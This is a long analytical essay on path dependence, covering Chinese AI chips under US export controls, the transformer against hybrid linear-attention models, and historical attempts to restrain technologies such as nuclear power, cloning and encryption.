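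Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market differ widely, but all show it falling. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Bernstein that the share would fall to 8% in 2026, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive putting it at zero in May. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones, which may explain part of the gap.

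Chip counts overstate Huawei's position because each of its chips does less computing than one of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, the weaker chips themselves become the limit, because export controls keep Huawei from the most advanced manufacturing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

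CUDA turned out to be a smaller obstacle than the shortage of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has been moving its software from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. It has also published tools to help other developers use Huawei's Ascend chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's chip-design arm thinks leading laboratories care much less about CUDA than they did two years ago. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but its chairman also admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, which suggests that software isn't keeping customers away.

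Chinese companies had more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. A training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and a fault in a few can hold up the rest. Faults are less disruptive when a company runs a finished model for customers.

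### Redirection or delay

Most of the evidence on Chinese AI models points to delay. Moonshot, a Beijing company that rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it loses all its overseas capacity, it expects the interval between models to grow from six months to twelve or more, and one person who knows its operations told Reuters that the next model might come around the middle of 2027, instead of in January 2027 at the old pace. Nothing in these reports suggests that Moonshot would build a different kind of model.

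American companies have also contributed to the delays by beginning to block distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for a new model partly because distillation was blocked, according to Reuters' sources. A rule that took effect on 19 November can hardly have caused the missed date, though it may push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mostly slows the refinement of existing models, while losing rented chips slows the large training runs behind new ones.

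The controls may have changed the form of Chinese models a little. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that the chip shortage hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to serve customers. It reported that the shortage also encouraged them to make their models more efficient and to release them for anyone to download, so that foreign companies with better chips could run them. Efficiency and open release have other advantages, so the shortage may only have strengthened a choice that Chinese companies would have made anyway.

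Redirection looks most likely in the supply of chips. In December 2025 the United States said it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than it had allowed before. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Yet Nvidia later reported shipments worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. By then Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese chips and making them seek approval to import Nvidia's. The old trade did not come back when Washington partly lifted the ban, which is what you would expect under path dependence.

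Two things weaken that conclusion. First, Beijing's orders kept Nvidia out, and a government can withdraw an order faster than an industry can retrain its programmers. Second, China wanted its own chips before the controls began. Hooker mentions a $47 billion Chinese semiconductor fund in 2018, so Huawei would probably have gained some ground without any American ban. The controls may have delayed Chinese models while speeding up a shift to Chinese chips that was already coming.

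Either way, four years of pressure from the world's largest economy moved a large part of the Chinese market to new suppliers without changing the kind of computation the chips do. Huawei's chips multiply matrices, as Nvidia's do, and Chinese companies use them for much the same models.

Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan's test is how good a model Chinese developers can train entirely on Chinese chips. Another test would come if both governments allowed Nvidia's best chips back into China. If DeepSeek and Moonshot then returned to CUDA within a year or two, the controls would have caused a delay. If they stayed with Huawei despite the better chips, the controls would have changed the direction of the Chinese industry.

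## Testing the claim on AI methods

A company can replace all its chips without changing how it builds AI, so AI methods need a separate test. Most leading recent language models share one design, the transformer. Researchers abandoned an earlier, equally dominant approach to language processing within a few years.

### From hand-written rules to neural networks

Machine translation has the clearest record. From the 1950s linguists and programmers wrote translation rules by hand, with dictionaries, grammars and long lists of exceptions. In the early 1990s researchers at IBM instead used statistics from documents that people had already translated to work out which words tend to correspond. Faster computers and more translated text helped statistical systems overtake rules, which had been the main approach for about four decades.

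The statistical method then looked just as secure. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, whose system had learned from well over a trillion words. Its accuracy rose with each doubling of the text. Established researchers in the audience expected funders to reject their grant applications, and students thought their unfinished dissertations were irrelevant. For the next decade the method had Google's backing and free software that laboratories shared. The usual measure of translation quality, BLEU, compared phrases in a program's translation with phrases in a human one, and some researchers suspected that it favoured phrase-based statistical systems.

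Neural networks nevertheless swept the annual translation contests within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Research on the statistical method soon faded. Researchers had proposed the basic design of the neural approach in 1997 but revived it only in 2013, when graphics chips had made large networks practical to train. Image recognition had turned to neural networks slightly earlier. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best entry, as Seol (2026) recounts in *The Giant Hippocampus*.

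The challengers in translation had two advantages that other challengers may lack: they could train on the translated documents already collected for the statistical systems, and they could show a large gain in a public contest. The case is therefore good evidence that money, shared software and a favourable benchmark cannot protect a method from a much better one. It is weaker evidence about a rival that is only slightly better, or one that needs years of work before it can compete, like the neural design of 1997, which waited 16 years.

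### What could hold the transformer in place

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. This operation, called attention, lets the model connect "she" with "Maria" in "Maria dropped the glass because she slipped". The model repeats it in dozens of layers. During training it can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits graphics chips. But each time it runs attention, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. While the model writes, it must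 also keep the key and value of every earlier token in memory.

*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) argued that machine learning was extremely path dependent. Researchers had put years into software such as PyTorch and into learning how to get neural networks to work, and had published far more about neural networks than about other methods. Anyone trying another method had to build their own tools, had fewer ideas to borrow and could expect less reward. Each year of work on neural networks also made further work on them easier.

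Fishman and Hancox-Li's best evidence comes from image recognition. Transformers had overtaken an older design, the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. When researchers gave the older design some of the engineering improvements that had gone into transformers, it became competitive again on large collections of images. Part of the transformer's lead therefore came from the work people had put into it. Fishman and Hancox-Li also point out that when fields share one design, a researcher in one field can read papers in another and borrow its techniques. This benefit is an increasing return and a sensible reason to stay with the shared design.

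Seol goes further and calls the result a monoculture. Developers cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, and a transformer then treats them much like the words of a sentence. Seol blames the hardware lottery for this habit and contrasts it with the brain, where regions with different jobs have different structures. The habit does have a drawback, since image transformers did worse than good convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet alone, and caught up only with far more data. That matters to someone with few examples, such as a hospital studying a rare disease, but much less to a company with billions of images. The comparison with the brain is a weaker argument, because a structure that suits living tissue may not suit silicon.

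*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that shared tools and benchmarks "create momentum" and narrow the search for alternatives. It adds that models that write one token at a time accumulate errors, which makes long tasks unreliable. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't repair mistakes, it will complete 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time. But the best public models now succeed half the time at some tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't notice and fix their own mistakes.

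Benchmarks may also favour the leading design. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, warn that benchmarks and particular types of model can reinforce each other. Developers keep designs that score well and do little work on skills that no popular benchmark tests. This effect has limits, since the BLEU benchmark did not prevent the decline of statistical translation.

AI that writes software could add another kind of lock-in. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes a "software engineering lottery", in which organisations' existing skills, tools and production methods influence which kinds of AI-driven programming succeed. A company that has fitted its tests, records and working methods to one supplier's AI will find it expensive to leave. This ties customers to a supplier, but not to the design inside the model. A supplier can replace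 that design while its customers go on sending text and getting text back, so they have little to relearn, unlike typists who changed keyboards.

### The turn to reasoning

Until 2024 developers improved language models mostly by pretraining larger ones, or training them to predict the next token, on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and other companies soon released similar models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding lines of reasoning that end in correct answers.

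Developers also began to devote more computing power to each use of a model. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and software can recognise a correct answer. If the model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, without any further training. Many models now have a setting that lets the user choose how long the model reasons. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes such a setting in Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

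Reinforcement learning is now done at a very large scale. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model could safely run programs, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot could do this partly because it had saved computing power by using a more efficient form of attention.

So within about two years, companies redirected much of their effort from one way of improving models to another. This is evidence against a strong form of lock-in, although competition drove the change and nobody outside the industry steered it. The shift left the transformer in place, because reasoning models start out as ordinary pretrained models. But a model that reasons at length has to keep many more tokens in memory, which gave developers a stronger reason to look for alternatives to attention.

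### How the transformer's rivals stand

The main alternatives replace the growing store of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. In the simplest version, gated linear attention, the summary is a grid of numbers *S*, which the model updates at every token:

*S*(new) = *α* × *S*(old) + *v* × *k*ᵀ

Here *k* and *v* are the token's key and value, and multiplying them this way produces a grid that stores *v* under *k*. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to keep. To look something up, the model multiplies *S* by a query. A refinement called Gated DeltaNet removes some of what *S* already holds under *k* before storing *v*, so a new fact can replace an old one. State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size summary, but their designers derived the update rule from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

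Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, one layer of standard attention in a model of modest size needs 512 megabytes of memory, while one Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte. But the Gated DeltaNet layer's fixed-size summary must lose detail, so most developers who use such layers build hybrids, which keep some attention layers for looking up exact words.

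Early models of this kind did badly. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by a member of the Olmo Hybrid team, describes how Mamba and a hybrid called StripedHyena caused great excitement in December 2023 and then faded. They were hard to implement, lacked good software and did less well at larger sizes.

By late 2026 hybrids are common among the leading models that anyone can download. Qwen3.8-27B uses Gated DeltaNet in 48 of its 64 layers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with three linear-attention layers for every standard one, which can read a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation that standard attention would need. The largest example is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93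 layers use linear attention. In November Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which also changed the other 24 layers so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 releases from 14 model families in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. They found that attention designs were becoming more varied, with more hybrids, and that the leading open models still look up individual tokens. They work at Alibaba, which has bet on hybrids, but anyone can check the designs of open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about theirs. According to a guess in the Interconnects post, there is about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models uses this kind of layer.

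Diffusion language models instead change how text is generated. An ordinary model writes one token after another, while a diffusion model starts with blanks or noise and turns them into text over several passes, working on many positions at once. Google showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Many diffusion models use a transformer to generate the text, so diffusion could succeed without displacing the transformer. None of the leading open models described above uses diffusion, and its prospects are harder to judge than those of hybrids.

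### Results at equal budgets

The spread of hybrids does not prove that they are better. Moonshot says K3 trains about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the gain comes from the new architecture together with better data and training methods. To isolate the architecture's effect, researchers have to hold everything else as constant as they can.

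Merrill and colleagues did this with two models of about 7 billion parameters: Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, which replaces three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. Each model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, which Ai2, the institute behind both models, describes as roughly double the data efficiency. On a test of finding information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, the best version of the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. The comparison is close but not perfect because the team also changed some training settings.

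The advantage shrank later in development. The Interconnects post reports that after reinforcement learning and other final training, the hybrid was better than the transformer on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. The team had used a recipe developed for transformers, with example answers from other models that may not have suited the hybrid. Reinforcement learning also took more computing power on the hybrid, even though it should have needed less to run. The standard free software had less mature routines for the new layers, and the settings that prevented numerical errors slowed it down.

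This is the switching cost that Fishman and Hancox-Li described, but it looks temporary. The post estimated that the software needed another three to six months of work. Moonshot wrote and published its own routines for K3's new layers instead of waiting. As with CUDA, poor software mainly holds back small users.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a broader comparison at Meta, with 64 training runs of transformers and three kinds of linear model. The models had 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. Each run at the largest size cost about $100,000. Models of the same size had the same data, number of layers and evaluation method, and Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts a model) for each design.

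Even the simplest linear model beat the transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks after a small change let neighbouring tokens exchange information directly. But the linear models could not reliably find a person's birth year in a text of only 500 tokens, and each did worse at this than a transformer of the same size. In this case, benchmarks that people suspect of favouring the transformer failed to show its main advantage. Allen-Zhu suggests that the need to retrieve information may be the real reason hybrids keep some attention.

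*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) supports the same conclusion with the two Olmo models. The hybrid was better at keeping track of people and things in a text, while the transformer was better at copying earlier phrases and closing brackets. So attention seems to survive because it handles some tasks that the alternatives do poorly, rather than because of lock-in. The case for the pure transformer as the best design is weaker, and developers of open models have been moving away from it.

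### What stayed the same

Through all these changes, developers kept training neural networks on huge amounts of data with chips that multiply matrices, and they kept increasing the computing power. The data centres OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Capacity tripled in the year OpenAI introduced reasoning models and again the next year. Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Industry-wide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output.

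The preference for scale is older than the transformer, since Och's translation system also improved when its data doubled. Saphra and colleagues connect this to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that general methods that use more computing power are the most effective in the end. A method that survives a change of hardware and two changes of technique probably has real merit. But the preference also affects which ideas get tried, because a company with a trillion words of text will see a method as a failure if it works well with little data but doesn't improve with more.

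Fast growth in computing power also weakens the incentive to change designs. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a design that halves the computing power needed for training provides the same gain as about six months of growth. A cautious company may prefer to wait. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the company would have to wait about 20 months for the same gain.

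Such a slowdown is likely unless the economy changes a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total, and to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year. Chips and methods would still improve, but companies would have more to gain from designs that need less computation. The best opportunity to change AI methods may therefore come when spending growth slows.

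### An experiment to tell lock-in from merit

If the transformer, or neural networks in general, lead on merit, they should still win when rivals get the same money and equally good software. If they lead because of lock-in, a rival should win on those terms and lose only when it has to use today's tools. The two Olmo models come close to the lock-in pattern, since the hybrid learned more from each token but took more computing power in reinforcement learning.

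A proper test would report how many calculations each design needs and what they cost in dollars with existing software. It would tune each design separately, continue through reinforcement learning, and check skills such as retrieval that standard benchmarks miss. It would also have to be large enough to show differences between designs, most of which disappeared when Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on only 100 billion tokens. Four designs with three learning rates each would need 12 runs. At the 8-billion-parameter size, these would cost about $1.2 million before any reinforcement learning, or roughly a millionth of what the industry invests in a year.

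This contest would be fair to hybrids, which have had several years of work, but less fair to something like a neuromorphic model, because researchers have been improving transformers for nine years. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to know whether a neglected approach is better is to invest as much in it as in the dominant one. Nobody is likely to spend a trillion dollars on that, but a funder could give several neglected approaches equal budgets for about three years. If one of them improved faster than transformers had at a similar stage, and companies still ignored it although switching would pay for itself, that would be strong evidence of third-degree path dependence, the kind that people could correct.

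Small artificial tests could help choose which approaches to fund. Allen-Zhu used them to predict several of the large-scale results with models of under 100 million parameters, and each run cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much. But the test's designer decides which skills count, so an approach with an unfamiliar strength could still fail.

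## Comparing technologies that were stopped, slowed or turned

Besides chips and AI methods, people have tried to hold back or redirect bombs, power stations, spinning machines and encryption. The record of those attempts, which forecasters call a reference class, can supply a first guess about the next one. If governments had tried to hold back 40 comparable technologies and succeeded with 10, the first guess for a similar attempt would be a 25% chance of success, which a forecaster would then adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case. It is hard to decide which cases are comparable and to find the ones that people have forgotten.

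### Maas's list

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back from or abandoned a technology, whether by their own choice, by agreement or under outside pressure. Maas described this preliminary longlist on the LessWrong forum, posting as MMMaas, and rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons would carry over to very advanced AI. The ratings are subjective, and Maas says many of the cases need much more research.

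In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas describes several technologies that were delayed or abandoned. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

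In all these cases something did not happen, or happened late, but they have little else in common. The flying shuttle, for example, is no evidence about whether a government can restrain a technology, because nobody was restraining it.

Other cases may have been technical or economic failures. Maas notes that electric cars were level with petrol cars in the American market in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But a kilogram of petrol held several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, so anyone who wanted to tour had a practical reason to buy a petrol car. Cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. The American military research agency DARPA dropped its programme to build "machines that think" after ten years without building one.

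Maas accepts that the reasons are often hard to establish, but also warns of the opposite mistake. When a government gives up a weapon because it is dangerous, people may later assume the weapon could never have worked.

Both mistakes are easier to avoid with a strict rule for what counts. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Few cases have passed a close look. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated and 11 more that look plausible.

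### Five attempts and how they ended

**Nuclear power.** In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, no reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. Construction of the 2023 reactor began in 2013, so the gap between starts on completed reactors was 35 years rather than 45.

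Safety rules and public opposition held nuclear power back in the United States. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that American safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. Until about 1970, costs had been falling as Wright's law predicts. Once companies built fewer plants, they learned less, so plants stayed expensive, which further discouraged construction. Americans ended up using nuclear power less widely, while France went on building plants.

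**Human cloning.** In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, though the United States has no federal law against it. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned person has been born, so people's choices have so far affected whether the technology exists at all.

Practical obstacles helped the bans on human cloning hold. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two healthy babies from 79 embryos. Few parents or doctors would accept those odds, and infertile couples have other treatments. The taboo alone might not have prevented human cloning, since a Chinese researcher, who was later imprisoned, produced genetically edited babies despite a similar taboo.

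**Nuclear weapons.** People limited which countries have the bomb, though they did not prevent it from being built. Maas counts 31 to 38 national weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. About ten countries have the bomb today. The limit has held since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Attempts to control nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. Secrecy failed because Soviet spies got into the American project. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one explanation is that it saw the plan as a way to make America's lead permanent. The treaty became possible only when both superpowers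 could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

**Britain's machinery ban.** From the 1780s Britain prohibited the export of textile machinery and the emigration of the workers who could build it. Samuel Slater, trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the machines there largely from memory. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes frequent smuggling of workers, machines and blueprints until Parliament gave up and repealed the last of the restrictions in the 1840s. By their account, the ban did little to slow the technology's spread, and at most changed when some foreigners got the machines.

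**American limits on encryption.** During the Cold War the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In the 1990s companies could freely export encryption products only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found such a key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on about 250 computers.

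Meanwhile anyone abroad could get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann had released a free program, PGP, in 1991, and it spread over the internet. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and the government lifted most of the limits in 2000. For about a decade, the limits had weakened the encryption that many foreigners used. Some of the damage lasted longer. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old short keys.

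### Whether people give up only what they can replace

Perhaps societies give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. This rule is close to the exception that Barnett and colleagues make for technologies without an overwhelming advantage, and most of the cases so far fit it. Countries that stopped building reactors burned coal and gas instead. The countries that abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, had nuclear bombs. Many governments that dropped their own bomb programmes had an ally's bombs to protect them. Countries agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers soon had replacements for most uses.

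The decline of large technical systems is perhaps the best evidence. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, extend Hughes's account past the point where a system gains momentum. A mature system may go through reconfiguration, when its operators adapt and keep control, and contestation, when others challenge that control. It may then recover or decline. In all three of their examples of decline, a rival system took over.

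- In France, rail carried over 70% of goods in the 1920s and under 40% by the 1970s. Road transport rose from about 10% to over 50%.
- Electric streetcars provided all public transport in American cities in 1914. By 1937 only 4% of the cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half relied on buses alone.
- British coal declined from the 1930s to the 2010s as oil, gas and nuclear power replaced it. Output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015.

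Governments sped up the last of these by passing clean air laws after the London smog of 1952 and privatising electricity in the 1990s. Even so, Sovacool and colleagues conclude that established systems seldom decline completely. The streetcar companies used the law to put most of their first competitors, unlicensed taxis, out of business, but then lost to faster, more comfortable buses.

Geoengineering does not fit the rule well. One form would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Large countries would each gain at least tens of billions. Cutting emissions, the obvious alternative, costs far more and works much more slowly. Yet no large country sprays the particles. Governments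 say they know too little about the risks, and they know too little partly because most climate scientists and some environmental groups have opposed the research.

Vaccine trials are another hard case. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ordinary trials also showed whether the vaccines worked, but they could not make up for the lost time. Researchers first tried a challenge trial for a Covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

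These two cases suggest a second rule, that people hold back when no particular person or company stands to profit. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. But genetically modified crops in Europe fit this rule poorly. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* describes them as a highly profitable technology that powerful companies were keen to sell, yet protesters in the late 1990s turned much of Europe against them. The case does fit the first rule, because ordinary crops were a good substitute.

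### When "not yet" explains everything

A defender of the substitutes rule can say that countries have not given up geoengineering and just do not need it yet. That may be true, since the particles would act within months or years and the worst warming is still to come. But a defender could explain away any counterexample this way, just as a determinist can always say that Mesoamericans would have built carts given a few more centuries.

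One precaution is to define a good substitute before looking at the cases, for example as something that provided at least 80% of the benefit at no more than twice the cost when people made the decision. Under that definition, emissions cuts would probably not be a good substitute for geoengineering, and deciding whether ordinary vaccine trials qualify would require a calculation.

The other method is to count the years that a restraint has lasted, using the same calculation that Clancy used for unpublished ideas. If the yearly chance that somebody breaks a restraint were 5%, it would survive 50 years only 8% of the time. If the chance were 1%, it would survive 61% of the time. So a restraint that has lasted 50 years is good evidence that the yearly chance is well below 5%, even if somebody breaks it tomorrow. Cloning has a shorter record, 29 years without a cloned person. That would happen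 only 5% of the time if the yearly chance were 10%, but 23% of the time if it were 5%.

The calculation also shows how little evidence the record provides about very long periods. AI Impacts notes that most of the known pauses have lasted about 50 years. If a restraint has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. The yearly chance may also change, since warming will increase the pressure to use geoengineering and better techniques could make cloning safer and more tempting.

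### A redirection that economists measured

People can improve a substitute by working on it, but the substitutes rule only considers whether one exists. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) measured how much prices affect that work in the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They used patent records from 80 countries and concentrated on inventions valuable enough for their owners to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States. They found 6,419 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, for the internal combustion engine.

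They wanted to know whether firms facing higher fuel prices did more clean research. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of tax, and car firms rely on different national markets. So they calculated a fuel price for each firm, giving more weight to the countries where it had taken out more patents before 1986. A rise in American fuel tax therefore raised this price more for a firm with most of its patents in the United States than for one with most of them in Japan. They then followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

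A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. But a firm's past patents also mattered. The estimates imply that a firm with twice as many past dirty patents as an otherwise similar firm would produce 47% more new dirty patents and only 10% more clean ones. Having twice as many past clean patents was associated with 24% more new clean ones. Firms also did more clean research if their inventors worked in countries where other firms were doing it.

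Doubling a firm's past dirty patents cuts its ratio of clean to dirty patents by about a quarter. On the same estimates, a fuel price about 21% higher would restore the ratio. Path dependence in this industry was strong, but a government could overcome it by raising fuel prices.

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes instead of fuel prices, the effects were less than half as large. With one of their other statistical methods, they found no clear effect on clean patents. Subsidies for clean research had no detectable effect on clean patents either, perhaps because most of the money went into making ordinary engines more efficient.

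They also simulated the years after 2005 to see when the total number of clean patents would overtake the dirty total, with older patents counting for less. With fuel prices unchanged, this would happen well after 2030. If fuel prices rose permanently by 10% worldwide, it would still happen after 2030. A 40% rise would bring it forward to 2020, or to 2022 if the higher prices also slowed economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year.

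A 40% rise is large, but prices rose by a similar amount in the 1990s. In a version of the simulation where past patents no longer helped firms to produce new ones, the same rise had much less effect. Accumulated knowledge at first keeps firms with the old engine, but once they have enough clean patents, it pulls them towards the new one.

In the simulation, clean technology eventually overtakes dirty technology even without a tax, so the tax mainly affects when this happens. Carmakers were already shifting toward clean technology, as yearly clean patents rose from 10% of the number of dirty patents in the 1980s to 60% by 2005. Patents also measure what firms are researching, not which cars people drive. The study is still the best measurement of a government's power to change what an industry works on, and it suggests that this power is considerable when the industry already has an alternative.

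### What the successes had in common

The table compares the five attempts with geoengineering and the car engines. The entries in the last three columns are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | What people changed | How long | Good substitute? | Quick gain for whoever broke ranks? | Easy to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | How widely people used it | 35 years between construction starts | Yes | No | No |
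| Human cloning | Whether it exists, so far | Since 1997 | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | Who has them | Since 1970 | For countries with a nuclear ally | Yes | No |
| British machinery | Little, perhaps the date | About 60 years in law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption | Strength of foreign products | Until 2000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Geoengineering | Whether anyone uses it, so far | Since the 1970s | No | Partly | No |
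| Car engines | What firms researched | While prices stayed high | Yes | Yes | No |

Britain's machinery ban and the limits on encryption were the two clear failures, and the only two restrictions that people could easily evade. A mechanic could memorize a design and take it abroad, and anyone could send a program over the internet. Geoengineering suggests that restraint can last without a good substitute, and nuclear weapons suggest that it can last even when a country would gain from breaking it.

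Seven cases are too few to prove that evasion is what matters. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, so several rules would fit seven cases equally well. Most of the underlying research is also thin. For *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of precedents for restraining AI, each of six cases took two to five hours to research.

Maas thinks governments and companies can more easily hold back from developing a technology when it needs many years of work with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. Maas judges that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. AI Impacts adds that memorable accidents, such as the Fukushima nuclear disaster, may also matter, since opponents can cite them for decades.

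AI resembles both the technologies that were successfully restrained and those that were not. Training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, like nuclear plants, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, like an encryption program. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, much sooner than a nuclear plant could. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, is a better guide to AI regulation than nuclear power is, because countries would gain so much from having AI.

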